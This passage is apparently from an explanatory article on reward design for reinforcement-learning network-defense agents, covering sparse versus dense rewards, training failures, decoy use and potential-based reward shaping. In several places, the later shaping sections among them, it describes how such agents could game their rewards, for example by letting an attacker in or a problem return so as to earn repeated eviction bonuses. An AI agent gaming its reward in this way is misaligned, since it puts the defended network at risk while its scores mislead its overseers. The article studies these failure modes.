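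Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparse defenders might have allowed Impacts because they didn't try enough different behavior in training (a problem of exploration), and that better settings could solve this. The same could easily be true of the standard defenders.

They also offer an explanation based on the penalties. Restoring an enterprise server avoids enough penalties to offset the penalty for the Restore in one step, while restoring a user host takes ten steps to do so, so a defender may learn to restore only servers. The standard defenders used 57 of their 86 Restores on enterprise servers and 16 on user hosts. Meanwhile, the attacker kept its route through the user subnet and could keep returning to the servers.

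This explanation is plausible, but it describes how training can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best one under these penalties. Stopping B-line on a user host avoids much larger losses later, and CardiffUni's score shows that a defender trained on the standard reward can avoid getting stuck.

The same distinction applies to other objections from Bates and colleagues. They criticize the reward for penalizing a foothold on the operational server no more than one on an enterprise server, although an attacker on the operational server is a single action away from Impact. They also object that operational hosts have the same penalty as user hosts, despite being closer to the target.

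But the penalties for later damage already account for the risk from a machine's position in the network. Adding a separate reward term for position might speed up learning, but the best policy doesn't require it.

### Why the standard defenders may have learned so little

The 2026 study trained its defenders for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. In the 2023 study, Bates and colleagues trained for 75,000 episodes and found no significant improvement after 50,000. They also used the winner's training settings, including a learning rate almost seven times as high as the 2026 study's. The 2026 defenders may have needed more training or better settings.

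Another possible cause is the training software. PPO trains one part of its network to choose actions and another to predict future rewards. Bates and colleagues found that the standard version of their software limits the combined size of the updates to both parts. If the predictions are far off, correcting them uses up most of the limit, and the part that chooses actions hardly changes. This made learning "highly ineffective" in one of their Yawning Titan experiments, where they shifted the sparse positive reward up or down by a constant. They modified the software to treat the two parts separately.

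The standard Challenge 2 reward could easily cause this problem. A defender that picks actions at random loses more than 700 points to B-line in 100 steps, so the predictions have to cover a wide range. Totals under the sparse positive reward always lie between 0 and 100. Retraining the standard MiniCAGE defenders with the modified software would be an obvious test, but Bates and colleagues don't report doing this.

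The poor DQN results suggest that this limit can't be the whole explanation, because DQN doesn't train a separate policy in this way. But the DQN defenders also used nearly default settings, so their results don't rule out poor training in general.

The 2023 study provides direct evidence that a seemingly harmless change to a reward can ruin training. Bates and colleagues retrained CardiffUni's defender 15 times on each of several altered versions of the standard reward, then scored all the resulting defenders by the original penalties. The table gives the average scores for 100-step episodes.

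| Reward used in training | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the 1-point and 10-point penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Standard, but +0.1 for every step without a penalty | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| Standard, but +1 for every step without a penalty | −15.85 | −17.21 |

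Dividing every penalty by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but the defender's losses to Meander rose from 17 to almost 44 points. Seen alone, these scores could be mistaken for evidence that the smaller penalties encouraged bad behavior.

The defenders trained on the smaller penalties seem to have given up the user hosts. Between steps 50 and 100, they lost about 0.53 points per step. Losing all four user hosts other than User0 would account for 0.4 points of that. The training penalty of 0.01 per host was perhaps too small for the defenders to learn from.

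The fourth row's score is almost the same but may have a different explanation. Each Restore there incurs a penalty of 10, while losing a user host still incurs only 0.1 per step, so restoring one takes 100 steps to make up for the penalty. Giving up the user hosts might have been sensible under that reward. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the reward or the training was at fault.

None of these changes made a significant difference against B-line. The 2026 study tested its defenders only against B-line, so it could have missed differences that would be obvious against Meander.

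Bates and colleagues gave every reward the same settings and training time, so their 2026 study is a useful test of how easy the rewards are to learn from. Someone with limited time who has to use default settings may do better with the sparse positive reward, as long as occasional Impacts are acceptable. This doesn't mean an expert with more time should abandon the standard penalties.

### Decoys and the order of moves in Yawning Titan

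The experiments in Yawning Titan are simple enough that the best policy can be worked out by hand. Bates and colleagues arranged between 2 and 50 machines in a line, with the attacker entering at a fixed point. At each step the attacker attacks with 90 percent probability, and its attacks succeed unless a decoy stops them. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy.

Under the sparse positive reward, the defender gets +1 for each step that ends with no compromised machines. A simple dense reward instead subtracts one point for each compromised machine. If the attacker moves first, restoring the newly compromised machine in every step earns the defender the best possible total under both rewards.

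On the 50-machine network, all 25 defenders trained on the sparse positive reward found this policy, but none of those trained on the dense reward did. On the 10-machine network, 25 defenders trained on the sparse reward found it, compared with 7 trained on the dense one. This is the study's strongest evidence for the sparse reward, and it concerns how easily a program learns. The dense reward's goal can't explain the failures in this case.

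Bates and colleagues also tested whether the sparse reward did better because it was positive. When they changed it to 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, it worked about as well as before on the 10-machine network. A dense reward of +1 for every healthy machine did about as badly as the other dense rewards. So the positive sign doesn't explain the sparse reward's advantage.

Even the sparse positive reward can give a misleading total. When the attacker moved first, defenders earned a perfect 100 points in 100 steps because they always cleaned up before the simulator calculated the reward. The attacker still took a machine in about nine steps out of ten, so the ground-truth score recorded an average of 0.9 compromised machines per step, which is the best any defender can do when it moves second.

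The order of moves also determined how defenders used decoys. The table shows decoys as a share of all actions, averaged over the network sizes. The last column is for a dense reward that adds penalties of 0.25 for a decoy and 0.5 for a Restore.

| Order of moves | Sparse positive | Dense, actions free | Dense, actions priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 0% | 12% | 19% |
| Defender first | 99% | 40% | 58% |
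| Mixed | 41% | 11% | 18% |

The sparse positive reward didn't penalize decoys, but defenders trained on it placed them only when they were useful. When the attacker moved first, the defenders used no decoys, because a decoy would come too late to stop the attack and Restore was the better action. When the defender moved first, decoys made up almost all of its actions, because a decoy then stops the attack altogether, while a Restore comes before there is any damage to repair.

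Comparing the two dense rewards comes close to the missing experiment, which would penalize decoys in Challenge 2. Defenders used more decoys with the penalty than without it under all three orders of moves, probably because the same reward penalized Restore twice as much as a decoy. A defender choosing between two actions responds to their relative penalties, so penalizing decoys alone could well have led to fewer decoys.

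These results only partly carry over to Challenge 2. A decoy in Challenge 2 stays until something removes it, but in Yawning Titan it apparently protects a machine only during the step in which the defender places it, so the defender has to keep placing new ones. Decoys that carry no penalty are also most likely to accumulate during steps when the defender has nothing useful to do, and Yawning Titan has no real equivalent of those steps.

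Bates and colleagues describe attacker-first as the standard order in Challenge 2, but in Le and Stadler's model the defender acts first. If the order matters as much as it does in Yawning Titan, anyone who trains a defender needs to know which is right. A real attacker won't take turns, so a defender that relies on either order could do badly outside the simulator. With the mixed order, in which the attacker can sometimes act twice in a row, defenders trained on any of the rewards lost many more machines.

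Results in Yawning Titan also show that a sparse reward doesn't always make defenders use Restore less. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive defenders used Restore in every step, more than the defenders under either dense reward. That was the right policy for their reward, which doesn't count Restore's effect on users.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. The method is to give each state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to add the following reward whenever the game moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

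*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, a number at or slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Rewards of this form never change which policy is best.

The reason is easiest to see with *γ* equal to 1. The added rewards over an episode are then

(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + (Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_{T−1})) = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel out. If the final state always has the same potential, which designers can ensure by setting it to zero, every policy gets the same total extra reward from a given starting state. The extra reward can then guide learning without changing how policies rank.

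Suppose a designer adds 1 point for each eviction to encourage a defender to evict intruders. The defender could then earn 20 points by letting an attacker in and evicting it 20 times. A potential equal to the number of clean machines avoids this. The defender still gains 1 point for each eviction but loses 1 point each time the attacker takes a machine, so letting the attacker in and evicting it again earns nothing.

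Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to other kinds of added reward. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the program's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are.

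The Restore penalty in Challenge 2 doesn't have this form. On a clean machine without decoys, Restore and Sleep leave the network in the same state, so a reward based on potentials would have to be the same for both. The penalty makes Restore worse because restoring a machine disrupts users. Removing the penalty, as the sparse rewards do, therefore changes what the defender should do as well as how easily it learns.

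The positive rewards in the 2023 study can also change the best policy. If the defender gets +1 for every step without a penalty, it loses that point on each step it leaves an intruder on a user host, so a Restore there makes up for its penalty within two steps instead of ten. In practice, though, scores under the original penalties hardly changed, and Bates and colleagues saw no sign that defenders gamed the extra reward, for example by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised.

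It is unclear how useful the safe method would be for network defense. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can construct suitable potentials when a defender sees only part of the network's state. A simulator could calculate the potentials from its full state during training, but the resulting rewards might be hard to predict from what the defender observes.

Some designers add rewards precisely because they want different behavior. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the researchers tried this as a baseline for another method, which adjusts a policy after training. They trained defenders on the reward

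*r* = *r*_CAGE + *λ* × *r*_align

where *r*_CAGE is a rescaled version of the competition reward and *λ* sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus, *r*_align, is 1 if the defender's action improves a chosen security goal (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and 0 otherwise. They chose a bonus for good actions because serious harm to the machines that matter most for these goals is rare in training, so penalties for it would give the program little to learn from.

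The defender receives this bonus for the action itself and keeps it even if the improvement is later lost. If *λ* is large enough, a defender could earn more reward by letting a problem return and fixing it again than by preventing it.
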